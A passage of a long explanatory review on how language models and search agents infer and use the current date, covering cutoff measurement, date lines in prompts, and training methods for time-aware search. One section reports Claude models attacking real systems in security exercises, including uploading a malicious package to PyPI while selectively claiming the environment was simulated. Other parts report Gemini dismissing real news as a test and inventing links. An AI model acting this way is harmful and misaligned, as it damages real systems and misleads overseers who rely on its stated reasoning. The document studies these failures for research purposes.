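The stated year followed the data almost exactly. Moderate shifts into the future also moved the verb tense, but after shifts into the past, the tense still matched 2020. This suggests that training on old material could teach a model to state an earlier year while still using verb tenses that fit a date near its cutoff.

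Training a search agent differs from this because, when the retrieved passages are masked, it reinforces only what the agent writes itself, such as a query ending in "2018" or a remark about "this year". A frozen clock or an old answer key could still affect the date the agent assumes through that text, but the effect might be much weaker than when a model is trained to imitate every example. The model was also small, with about a billion parameters.

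Stating the year in the prompt is a much easier remedy, usually done in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues inserted the line "The current year is" followed by one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. When they had included such a line in fine-tuning, the small model stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. Among larger models, Qwen3.5-27B always stated the given year and matched it in tense 53.3% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B also always stated it but matched it in tense only 1.1% of the time.

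Most of those 351 years are far from the present, so the percentages are weak evidence about the usual case, where the real date is a year or two after the cutoff. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from making a decision about a news report. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a model that can repeat the date from its prompt will treat that date as the present in everything it writes. Editing the model's weights to change the tense didn't solve this either, because the year it stated stayed at 2022 or 2023.

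### Where a model's knowledge stops

If the assumed date depends on the training cutoff, knowing the cutoff would help. Developers publish one for many models, and users can ask the model itself, but the two dates often differ. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. One question was on what date the actor Adan Canto died. The models had no search tool and were told to reply "I don't know" instead of speculating. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method was used to look for dates at which the average score suddenly fell.

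| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
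| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Most of the 35 models named a cutoff earlier than the last measured drop. GPT-OSS-120B named one about two years too early, perhaps because the web contains so many replies from older chatbots whose knowledge did end in September 2021. A model that assumes the current date is the cutoff it names could therefore choose a date even earlier than its actual cutoff.

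Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops in one model reflect separate phases of training. That may be right for some models, but at least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have finished a phase of training in the same month. A change in the questions, or in the web text available to everyone, seems a more likely cause.

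A model without search is behaving well when it says "I don't know" about an event after its cutoff, and models that rarely refuse are more worrying. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, refused only 13% of the questions after its drop and scored badly on them, so it was mostly guessing. The refusals don't show disbelief, because the questions supply no evidence that a model could disbelieve. Refusals can also hide knowledge, as they did for the former capitals that Llama learned not to name.

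### Changing only the date in the prompt

Many open models come with a template, code that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Several of these templates automatically add today's date to the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested whether this affects models' answers on tasks unrelated to the date: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and following instructions. They ran six models with nine dates from 2024 to 2026 and kept everything else fixed. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between runs came from the date.

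Across combinations of model and test, switching between two of these dates changed a median of 6.6% of the items from right to wrong or wrong to right. The highest figure was 23.7%. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3%. Average accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

A rough calculation suggests that they cancelled about as well as coin tosses would. Each test had 96 items, so 6.6% is about 6.3 items. If each of these is equally likely to change in either direction, the expected net change is

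√(2 × 6.3 / π) ≈ 2.0 items, or 2.1 percentage points

which is close to the 2.3 that Zahran and colleagues observed. The date seems to have worked mainly as a source of noise here, with no date in this range reliably making the models better or worse. Changing the batch size, a technical setting for how many questions the computer processes together, altered about as many answers as moving the date by a day.

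The researchers also searched across all years for the dates that most disrupted the models, and the two Llama models did much worse on these. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the multiple-choice test by 36.5 points. The Llama models often refused to answer and questioned the date, as in "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". Their template prints that cutoff directly above the date, which probably prompts the comparison.

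Further tests make it doubtful that this is reasoning about time, and the exact string of characters evidently matters a great deal. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same test by more than 5.2 points. If the year 3846 were itself the problem, the day shouldn't matter much. For the smaller Llama model, the harmful dates were in 1941 and 1963. Moving the printed cutoff before those years removed most of the damage, as one would expect if the model were comparing each date with the cutoff. But moving the cutoff to the year 3000 also removed 40–61% of the damage, although the dates still came before it.

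So the study shows that models are sensitive to the date, but leaves open whether they understand it, because the tasks gave them no reason to use it. Qwen3-235B's gains from better date instructions showed that models can use a date to some extent.

The noise is a practical problem for anyone comparing agents. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards, and none fixes the date by default. Of 16 accepted papers that used a model with an automatic date, none reported the date. If researchers test one agent on Monday and another on Tuesday, a two-point gap on a small test could come from the difference in date. The date can also affect training. When Zahran and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on identical examples under different random dates, the first update pointed in a noticeably different direction, though they detected no difference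 in the finished models' behaviour.

### Gemini and the year 2024

The best-known case of a model with the wrong date involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day early and told the model that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first and accused him of trickery. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised. It wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

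The wrong guess is unremarkable, because Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, which makes 2024 the last year its training data covered well. Van Adrichem and colleagues' method also tends to give a year slightly before the cutoff. Gemini 3's fault was that it behaved as if it were nearly certain of the year, so even strong evidence would do little to change its estimate. All models are released some months after their cutoff, so they should assume that time has passed, and a user's statement of the year is normally good evidence.

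Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5, did the same. *Time craziness from the past*, a March 2025 post on Google's developer forum, reports that the model insisted it was May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". The model also said it had opened a website showing the current time and found May 2024 there, which the site can't have displayed. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, by another user, describes a model that assumed it was April 2024. Both months are close to the drops that Pęzik and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the assumed date is again near the end of the model's knowledge.

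Whether users ran into the problem depended on the product. According to the same forum discussion, Gemini's web app gave the right date while Google's site for developers didn't. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) reports a June 2025 test in which the app gave the right date, but programs that called the model directly did so only if the developer included the date in the request. Much of the difference between assistants that give the right year and those that don't may therefore come from whether the prompt includes a line stating the date.

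That may also explain a later report about Antigravity, Google's coding tool. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a user who was converting a website and accepted the model's offer to add references. All the links were invented, and the model's explanation was that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The Gemini app found several good, current links for the same purpose. The user suspected that Google had trained the coding model differently, but a missing date or search would be enough to cause the difference.

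Search doesn't always help. A developer complained in *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search* that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the 2025 Super Bowl hadn't happened yet, even with Google's search tool switched on. The model may not have used the tool, or may have searched for the wrong year.

In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published parts of the reasoning the model produced before its answers. The model had search, found correct information and was told the date. When asked who leads the Department of War, it found news pages from 2026 and wrote that they suggested an alternate reality or satire. When asked about the best language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculation about the future. When asked about the vice president hosting a broadcast from the White House, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that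 somebody was testing it. It also counted the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence of a test.

The answers were still nearly always reasonable. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the department, and the user complained mainly about the time it wasted on elaborate hypotheses. This is a fairly pure case of disbelief in current evidence, and a test that grades only final answers would miss it. The disbelief could still do harm. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered treating the question as a request for a forecast written as news, and a model that does this may well invent events.

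These reports don't show how common the behaviour is, because people publish conversations that are funny or alarming, not the thousands in which a model accepts the date. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions that other users had similar arguments with language models, for instance about who held political office, so the problem probably isn't unique to Gemini. But nearly all the detailed cases of a model treating current news as fiction involve Google's models.

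### What developers tell their models about the date

Google's advice suggests that it knows about the problem. Tabbit's *Google官方 结构化提示与Agent工作流*, a Chinese guide to prompting, reproduces the lines that Google proposes for Gemini 3 Flash and recommends them for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lines tell the model to use the date it has been given when writing search queries, and include the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another line states that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. The advice doesn't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash still gets the year wrong, since a developer may keep a precaution after it stops being necessary. Tabbit suggests having the program fill in the year automatically, which is sensible because the sentence will be wrong in 2027 if a developer pastes it unchanged.

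OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a guide for developers, instead recommends leaving the current date out of prompts because the model already has it. Presumably OpenAI adds the date itself. A user report about the earlier GPT-5.4 describes a built-in system prompt that contains the current date and can't be switched off.

That report, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, also shows what can happen when such a line is wrong. The built-in prompt gave June 2024 as the end of the model's knowledge, and the model declined to state later facts reliably. Another user got news up to June 2025 from it without web search. If both are right, one outdated line in the prompt kept the model from reliably stating a year of facts that were in its training data. Someone who saw only the model's answers might have attributed the problem to its training.

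When OpenAI began adding a sentence stating the knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o mini, an employee explained in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* that without it the model didn't know where its knowledge ended and made more mistakes about the past year. Some developers dislike the practice. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes essentially the same problem that Zahran and colleagues measured, but in a setting where developers can't remove the date.

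Anthropic has addressed disbelief more directly. Its *System Prompts* page says that the Claude apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, though programs that call Claude directly don't get this prompt. An older version, which a user posted in *What is the Claude system message Anthropic uses?*, tells Claude to answer like a well-informed person from April 2024 talking to someone from today's date, and never to describe events after its cutoff as rumours or unverified. This seems the right attitude for a model without search, because not knowing about an event isn't a reason to doubt it. Anthropic's page doesn't report any test of whether the wording changed Claude's behaviour.

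### Why a model might reject the date

Old pretraining data is the simplest explanation and accounts well for the year a model guesses, but it can't explain everything, because every model has old pretraining data and many accept a date in the prompt. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had both the date and the news in its context and used them as evidence that the situation was artificial. Not knowing about 2026 would make the news surprising, but something else must have made "this is a test" seem the best explanation.

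A model trained in thousands of invented or fixed-clock worlds may learn that odd dates and unfamiliar names usually mean it is in an exercise. Researchers who studied Gemini in contrived tests found that it often described the tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the tests really were artificial. Google hasn't published enough about Gemini's training to show how many such worlds it included, or whether the habit grew as the model trained in them.

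A third possibility is that developers have made models hard to manipulate. Users try to get around a model's rules by describing false situations, and attackers use prompt injection, so models need to be somewhat skeptical of surprising claims. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related tendency, in which the model may go back to what it learned in training if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by saying that crabs have never existed. A model whose knowledge ends in January 2025 may not be able to tell a true statement about 2026 from a false premise.

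This would explain why Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trickery and why Gemini 2.5 dismissed a screenshot. It fits the February case less well. Defences against manipulation normally teach a model to trust its system prompt more than a user or a web page, so a date supplied by the application should have been reassuring. Treating that date as a further sign of a test looks more like a habit learned from artificial scenarios. The three causes can easily work together, though. Old data makes the news surprising, caution makes the model reluctant to accept it, and experience of simulations gives the model a way to explain it.

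### When a stated belief may not be sincere

All of this assumes that the model's written reasoning can be trusted, which may be a mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. The suspicion of a simulation therefore came from the prompt rather than the date.

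In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic at first took this as the explanation for the attacks, but later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its own statements.

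Several experiments changed Anthropic's view. It restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence to make the environment look more real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single results from the incident to fresh copies of the model without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Measurements of the model's internal state weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than its words implied. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence selectively, in a way that let it continue the task.

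A different model in the same assessment seems to have been more sincere. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided it was in a complete replica, and stopped its attack as soon as it realised its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when the researchers reran the scene.

Gemini had no comparable incentive to call the news fictional, since the claim didn't permit it to do anything and only made its work longer. But its answers mostly relied on the pages that its reasoning dismissed. It may have treated the news as invented and answered as if the scenario were real, or the doubts in its reasoning may have had little influence on what it did. These two problems would need different remedies, because a model that treats its task as fiction could start inventing events when its search results run out, whereas doubts with little influence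 would mainly slow the model down.

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training data and found no single cause. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding the bias. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour made it rarer. This is some evidence against the idea that training in artificial environments is enough to make a model routinely treat situations as simulations, but it covers only Claude and a bias that the prompt had encouraged.

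The same experiments would work for dates. Google could restart Gemini just after it reads a news page from 2026, remove the sentence that calls the page satire, and see whether the answer changes. It could also show the page to a fresh copy of the model, once with the correct date and once without, and ask only whether the page is genuine. Repeating this with versions of the model saved before and after training in simulated environments would show whether that training made it more suspicious.

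## Methods for training agents to take account of time

A line in the prompt can give an agent today's date, but the agent still has to use it when an old page and a new one disagree. Several groups have changed the training itself to teach this, or a skill that should help with it. Their tests differ a lot in how close they come to real, recent facts:

| Change to the training | Facts in the test |
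|---|---|
| Dated questions with matching documents | Real laws, past and present |
| Search that stops at a cutoff date | Real events from April and May 2026 |
| Edited documents with a known right answer | An edited copy of the 2018 Wikipedia |
| A reward for abstaining | Standard question sets, not chosen for changed facts |
| A loss that switches from an old value to a new one | Mostly invented facts about people |
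| Further training on recent changes | Real Wikipedia changes from November 2025 to February 2026 |

None of these tests repeats the PayPal case, in which an agent on the live web has to choose between an outdated page and a new one. Invented worlds, live-web training and redesigned websites also vary what an agent practises on, but they don't tie different answers to different dates.

### One question in two worlds

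A developer can train an agent to take account of the date by asking it the same question in several worlds, each with its own date, documents and answer key. This requires a date-controlled tool, a term used in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025). A date-controlled search tool has an adjustable end date and returns only pages from before that date.

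Suppose an agent's memory ends in August 2025, so it remembers Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive. The developer asks it "Who is PayPal's CEO?" in two worlds, and the prompt gives each world's date as today's:

| | World of 30 June 2024 | World of 8 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newer pages name | Chriss | Lores |
| Older pages name | Schulman | Chriss or Schulman |
| Answer key | Chriss | Lores |
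| Recall earns | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat earns, on average | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Compare earns | 1 | 1 |

The figures for Repeat assume that the agent relies on an outdated page 30% of the time in the 2024 world and 60% in the 2026 world. The average reward over the two worlds is 0.5 for Recall, 0.55 for Repeat and 1 for Compare. Recall fails completely in the 2026 world, and Repeat loses reward in both.

Repeat loses only because each world still contains old pages. If the documents were an encyclopedia copied on that world's date, Repeat would earn a reward of 1 in both worlds. Giving each world its own date is enough to penalize Recall, but penalizing Repeat also requires outdated pages.

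An agent trained in the two worlds could still learn to go by the newest page, because neither world contains anything from after its own date. A third task would prevent this by keeping the documents up to August 2026 but asking who ran PayPal on 30 June 2024. Going by the newest page now gives Lores, which scores 0, while Compare gives Chriss, which scores 1.

Varying the date between worlds also keeps the agent from memorising one date as the present, as it could with a fixed clock. It might memorise the answers instead, so the developer needs many companies and should test the agent on ones it hasn't seen. The questions have to be about facts that changed between the two dates, because the policies all give the same answers about stable facts.

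Xian and colleagues tested three GPT models without training them. They gave the models abstracts of famous scientific papers with half or three quarters of the words missing, and let them search Google for results dated no later than three years before publication, the time of publication, or three years after it. The end date affected how well the models filled the gaps, though less so for the more capable models.

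In another test, the agent could choose which year to search, and by default it chose the latest one available. When the researchers told GPT-4-turbo to reason step by step, it tried other years too. It then did better at reconstructing abstracts of 2015 papers that had half their words missing, and their similarity to the originals rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a scale that goes up to 1. The same instruction made GPT-3.5-turbo worse. A capable model can evidently choose a sensible period to search, but it may not do so unless its prompt or training encourages it.

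### Laws with start and end dates

Law is well suited to dated training because every version of a statute has an official period of validity. For example, a Chinese criminal case from 2010 falls under the 2009 version of Article 74 of the Criminal Law, and applying the 2023 version would lead to the opposite conclusion about probation. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent, LegalSearch-R1, on such questions.

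One method uses a collection of every historical version of 16 major statutes, with each article labelled with the dates it was in force. When the agent searches this collection, a language model extracts the date from the query, and the search tool removes all versions that didn't apply then. The agent can also search the web, without this filter. The agent was trained on 3,584 questions, of which 2,104 named a year.

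In one test, agents must give the exact wording of an article in a given year. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text, compared with 54.0 for the best of the other search agents and 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model answering from memory. The filter accounts for most of this lead, since an agent that receives the right version only has to copy it. On the other six tasks, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1, compared with 36.7 for the best of the other search agents and 48.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

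The agent's search queries are better evidence of what it learned. Over 112 training steps, the number of queries with an explicit date rose from about 100 to more than 250, although the reward depended on the final answer and its format. An outcome reward can therefore teach an agent to use dates, at least when the questions include dates and the search tool responds to them.

Dated questions alone don't seem to be enough. Fan and colleagues trained the other search agents on the same legal data, but they wrote only 97 to 227 dated queries in the test, compared with 502 for LegalSearch-R1. The other agents also had different tools, and LegalSearch-R1's training included a term that strengthens updates where the model is uncertain what to write, such as when it plans a search. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

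In one inheritance dispute from 2001–2004, the agent learned from a web search that the Civil Code of 2021 had changed the rule about notarized wills. It then looked up the old Inheritance Law, under which an audio recording couldn't override a notarized will, and decided the case correctly. Agents without the date filter applied the 2021 code and reached the opposite answer.

This is fairly close to the Compare policy, and the facts are real. But the filter, which somebody had to prepare, did much of the comparing. To do the same for chief executives, a developer would need the start and end dates of every appointment, and most facts on the web have no official record like PayPal's notice to the regulator.

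### Hiding the outcome from a forecaster

Date-limited search is also useful for training agents to forecast. If a question is about a past event, the developer knows the answer and can reward the agent immediately, but the agent mustn't be able to search for it. The developer could instead ask about events whose outcomes aren't yet known, but waiting for those outcomes makes training very slow.

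*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes a similar restriction in a reinforcement-learning environment for agents that review scientific papers. The agents' search tool leaves out work that appeared after the review deadline, because the human reviewers couldn't have known about it.

In *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) restricted search by date for forecasting. They took 12,378 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, with outcomes from June 2025 to March 2026. For each question, they limited search to material published at least three days before the outcome. Their program added this cutoff to every query, then discarded any result whose publication date was too late, missing or unreadable. They also instructed the model in the prompt to treat the cutoff as its present.

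A large model, Kimi-K2.5, answered the questions with and without the restriction. The researchers then checked 200 attempts of each kind for information from after the cutoff. They found none in 88.5% of the restricted attempts, compared with 7.0% of the unrestricted ones.

With the search restricted, the model made 11.0 tool calls per question instead of 5.5, and the dates in its queries typically spanned 365 days instead of 123. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 74.3% because it could no longer look up as many outcomes. Telling the model about the cutoff without restricting the search gave an accuracy of 84.6%, so the prompt alone didn't stop it from finding the outcomes.

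Cai and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate these attempts, along with many ordinary search tasks. They tested the models on the forecasting questions in ForecastBench that had outcomes in May 2026. The test used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the questions. A lower score is better.

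| Examples used in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search only | 0.434 | 0.437 |
| Ordinary search and unrestricted forecasts | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| Ordinary search and date-limited forecasts | 0.255 | 0.200 |

The date limit helped both models, but only the larger one clearly beat a forecaster who always says 50%, whose squared error is (0.5)² = 0.25. The smaller model roughly matched that score. On another test, FutureX, the date-limited examples helped with the hardest questions but not with the easier ones. In May, the larger model scored 74.4 on one group of multiple-choice questions after training on date-limited examples, compared with 81.1 after training on unrestricted forecasts.

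These are real events from after the training data, which makes the results unusually relevant to current use. However, the models learned by imitation, and Cai and colleagues have only proposed using the restricted search for reinforcement learning. Forecasting also differs from looking up a current fact. An agent that never finds the outcome during training might learn to extrapolate from old pages when it should look for a newer report. Cai and colleagues attribute the weaker results on easy questions to distracting information from broad searches, but they didn't test whether such a habit contributed.

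### How later information leaks in

Limiting search by date does not reliably exclude later information. In Cai and colleagues' check, 23 of the 200 restricted attempts still contained some, although every page had an acceptable publication date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains several ways this can happen.

Web pages change without getting a new date, and old articles can have new headlines beside them. In one search limited to January–September 2024, a page dated 14 January 2024 mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors. The prize committee did not announce that award until October.

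The ranking of search results can also reveal later events, because a current search engine ranks the old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, although the date only became strongly associated with politics in 2021. Removing later pages doesn't fix this, since the pages returned are old. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word matching or an older ranking model, but either may well find worse pages.

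The choice of questions can reveal the answer too. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a developer uses this question in 2025 because its outcome is already known, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

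Training can also leak later information through the model's memory. If the agent practises on "Who will win the election?" before "Who will win the primaries?", it may have learned something from the first answer that helps with the second. Sorting the questions by date removes this problem, but according to Paleka and colleagues it still doesn't properly imitate predicting events further ahead.

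Leaks affect questions about current facts differently from forecasting questions. A forecaster that finds a leaked outcome earns a reward for looking up the answer. But suppose PayPal's leadership page has a publication date in 2023 and now names Lores. Because of that date, the page would be included in a snapshot of June 2024, for which the correct answer is Chriss. An agent that believed the page would lose its reward, so such leaks could teach an agent to distrust the newest information it finds.

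### Edited documents with a known effect

A developer can avoid leaks from the live web by editing a fixed collection. EchoSpec, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, does this with the 2018 Wikipedia. For each question they identified the passage that states the answer, which they call the primary evidence, and then made one of five edits:

| Edit | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary evidence | Keep its answer |
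| Add copies of a false claim | Keep its answer |
| Add copies of the true claim | Keep its answer |
| Change the primary evidence to state another answer | Give the new answer |
| Delete the primary evidence and other passages with the answer | Abstain |

The true and false copies have the same wording except for the answer. An agent can't tell them apart by their style or by counting them, so it has to find the primary evidence.

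Across twelve ordinary agents (five models without search training and seven released search agents), eight false copies overturned 58–73% of the answers that had been correct on the unedited collection.

EchoSpec trains an agent in two stages, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the first stage, a larger model receives a hint about which articles lead to the answer and writes example searches that get past the copies. The researchers then remove the hint, and the smaller model learns to imitate the examples. This stage is necessary because the untrained model rarely searched past the copies, which left reinforcement learning few such searches to strengthen.

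The second stage is reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- 1 for the right answer after retrieving the primary evidence, or for abstaining when it is missing;
- 0.25 for the right answer without having retrieved that evidence;
- 0 for abstaining when the question has an answer;
- −0.1 for anything else, such as a wrong answer.

There is also a small bonus for finding the relevant articles, whatever the agent then answers. Suppose the agent has found the primary evidence and its answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better if

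p > 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9%

Without that evidence, a right answer earns only 0.25, and the threshold rises to 0.1 / 0.35 ≈ 29%. Yang and colleagues had to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation for these thresholds to matter in training, because that division can cancel the effect of a penalty's size.

The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The version in the middle column trained on the same questions with an ordinary reward for matching the answer key.

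| Result | No search training | Ordinary reward | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned by eight false copies | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Primary evidence found despite eight false copies | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Right answer despite eight false copies | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstained after deletion | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

EchoSpec more than halved the damage from the copies. Imitation alone reduced it to 47.2%, and the second stage reduced it further. But the agent still found the primary evidence in only about a quarter of cases, and it depended partly on familiar wording. Eight copies overturned 19.0% of right answers when the same model wrote the training and test copies, but 38.8% when a different model wrote the test copies.

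A filter can achieve some of this without training. TrustRAG, which groups retrieved passages and discards those that look planted, reduced the share of overturned answers to 22.8% for the untrained model. But with the filter, that model gave the right answer only 9.4% of the time, because a filter can't recover a passage that the agent never retrieved. Adding the filter to EchoSpec reduced the share of overturned answers to 12.8%.

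The result for deleted evidence is weaker than it looks, because EchoSpec's agent also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, only about ten percentage points less than after deletion. In one successful case, Yang and colleagues had removed the passages that gave the childhood nickname of the American football player Colin Kaepernick. EchoSpec's agent searched three times, found nothing and abstained, while the agent trained with the ordinary reward made up a nickname.

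The changed passages are the most relevant to outdated facts. They resemble a Wikipedia page after an editor replaces Chriss with Lores, except that Yang and colleagues' new answers were false. EchoSpec's agent gave the new answer in 13.5% and 16.9% of cases on the two test sets. The untrained model did so in 7.9% and 10.2% of cases, and AutoRefine, a search agent with ordinary training, in 20.1% and 23.1%. Yang and colleagues found that their agent sometimes abstained when the changed passage contradicted its memory.

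The agent also got the least training of this kind. Changed passages made up a tenth of the edited worlds in the second stage and none of the examples in the first. Adding more might help, but it would also reward an agent for believing any page that contradicts what it knows. Because the documents have no dates to compare, EchoSpec can at best teach an agent to look for PayPal's own announcement behind many pages that name Chriss, but not to notice that those pages were once right.

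Training takes only about two hours on four high-end graphics processors. Developers also need questions for which they know exactly which passage contains the answer. EchoSpec's agent loses some correct answers by abstaining. It got 34.9% right over seven standard question sets, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, although it was right more often when it did answer (47.1%).

### A reward for abstaining

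Developers can also reward abstention without editing any documents. The size of the reward is hard to choose, because abstaining is much easier than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.05 for abstaining. A model that hadn't yet learned to search came to abstain on 99.9% of questions.

GRPO probably contributed to this. If the model abstains in two of a group's eight attempts and is wrong in the other six, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, whether the reward for abstaining is 0.05 or 1. A model that rarely finds the right answer will produce many such groups.

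Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. It first measures p, the share of attempts in which an earlier version of the agent got the question right, and counts anything below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, which worked best, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the agent gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Answering is the better choice when the agent's chance of being right is above roughly 25%. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it if the agent abstains too rarely.

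For a model first trained to imitate good searches, AWA-RL raised precision (the share of given answers that were correct) from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55.2% to 52.9%. With a fixed reward of 0.2, precision was about the same, but the model answered only 48.8% of all questions correctly.

The benefit may not carry over to other conditions. Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent on questions with deleted evidence, and in one of their test sets it never explicitly abstained. In 59.6% of attempts on that set, it asked for a fifth search when the limit was four, so it might have abstained in some of these with a larger limit. But it gave wrong answers in 26.8% of attempts.

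An outdated answer key would distort this reward as well. If the key still lists Chriss and the agent remembers him, p is close to 1 and the agent gets almost no reward for abstaining, even if it has good reason to doubt its memory. An agent that correctly answers Lores has a measured success rate near zero, so the method would reward it for abstaining. Zhang and Fan's group used question sets that weren't designed around changing facts, so the results don't show how well an agent abstains when its information is out of date.

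### Teaching a model when a fact was true

Some researchers have tried to put the dates into the model's memory. In *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), a person first prefers Boston and later Seattle, and the model should give the answer that was valid at the time of the question. The model receives the time as a set of numbers fed into its internal layers, and its prompt contains no dated records.

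The training uses the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two values:

m = log p(new value) − log p(old value)

This should be negative before the change and positive after it. With a margin μ, the loss is

max(0, μ + m_before) + max(0, μ − m_after)

Suppose the margin is 1 and the model gives Chriss a probability of 0.6 and Lores 0.2, both before and after PayPal's change. Then m is log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 at both times. The first part of the loss is 0 because the model rightly prefers Chriss before the change. The second part is 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of Lores relative to Chriss for times after the change.

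With 25 changed facts, the model preferred the new value after the change in 38% of cases without this loss and in 82% with it. With 100 changed facts and an extra tag for the order of events, it preferred the new value after the change in 95% of cases and the old value before it in 99%. But these tests used the same points in time as the training.

Siavoshian and colleagues then trained new models on data that left out questions asked five to nine days after a fact was recorded, and tested them on questions asked at seven days. To get a pair right, a model had to answer correctly both before and after a change. The new models got none of the 62 pairs right. A model that read the full dated history in its prompt got 59 right, and one that retrieved four dated records got all 62.

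The test put the trained model at a slight disadvantage, because the order tag stayed fixed although it had carried information during training. Even so, the model seems to have learned which answer to give at particular times without learning how long each answer was valid. The same could happen to a search agent trained in only two dated worlds. The simpler approach worked far better here, though it used about 144 prompt tokens instead of 5. It also had an advantage, because the program removed all records dated after the question.

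### Updating the model

If an agent's memory is out of date, a developer can train the model on the facts that have changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests this with TempWiki, which compares copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. Each of the three comparisons provides 500 changed facts for training. Another 50 changed facts test what the model has learned, and 50 unchanged ones test what it has lost.

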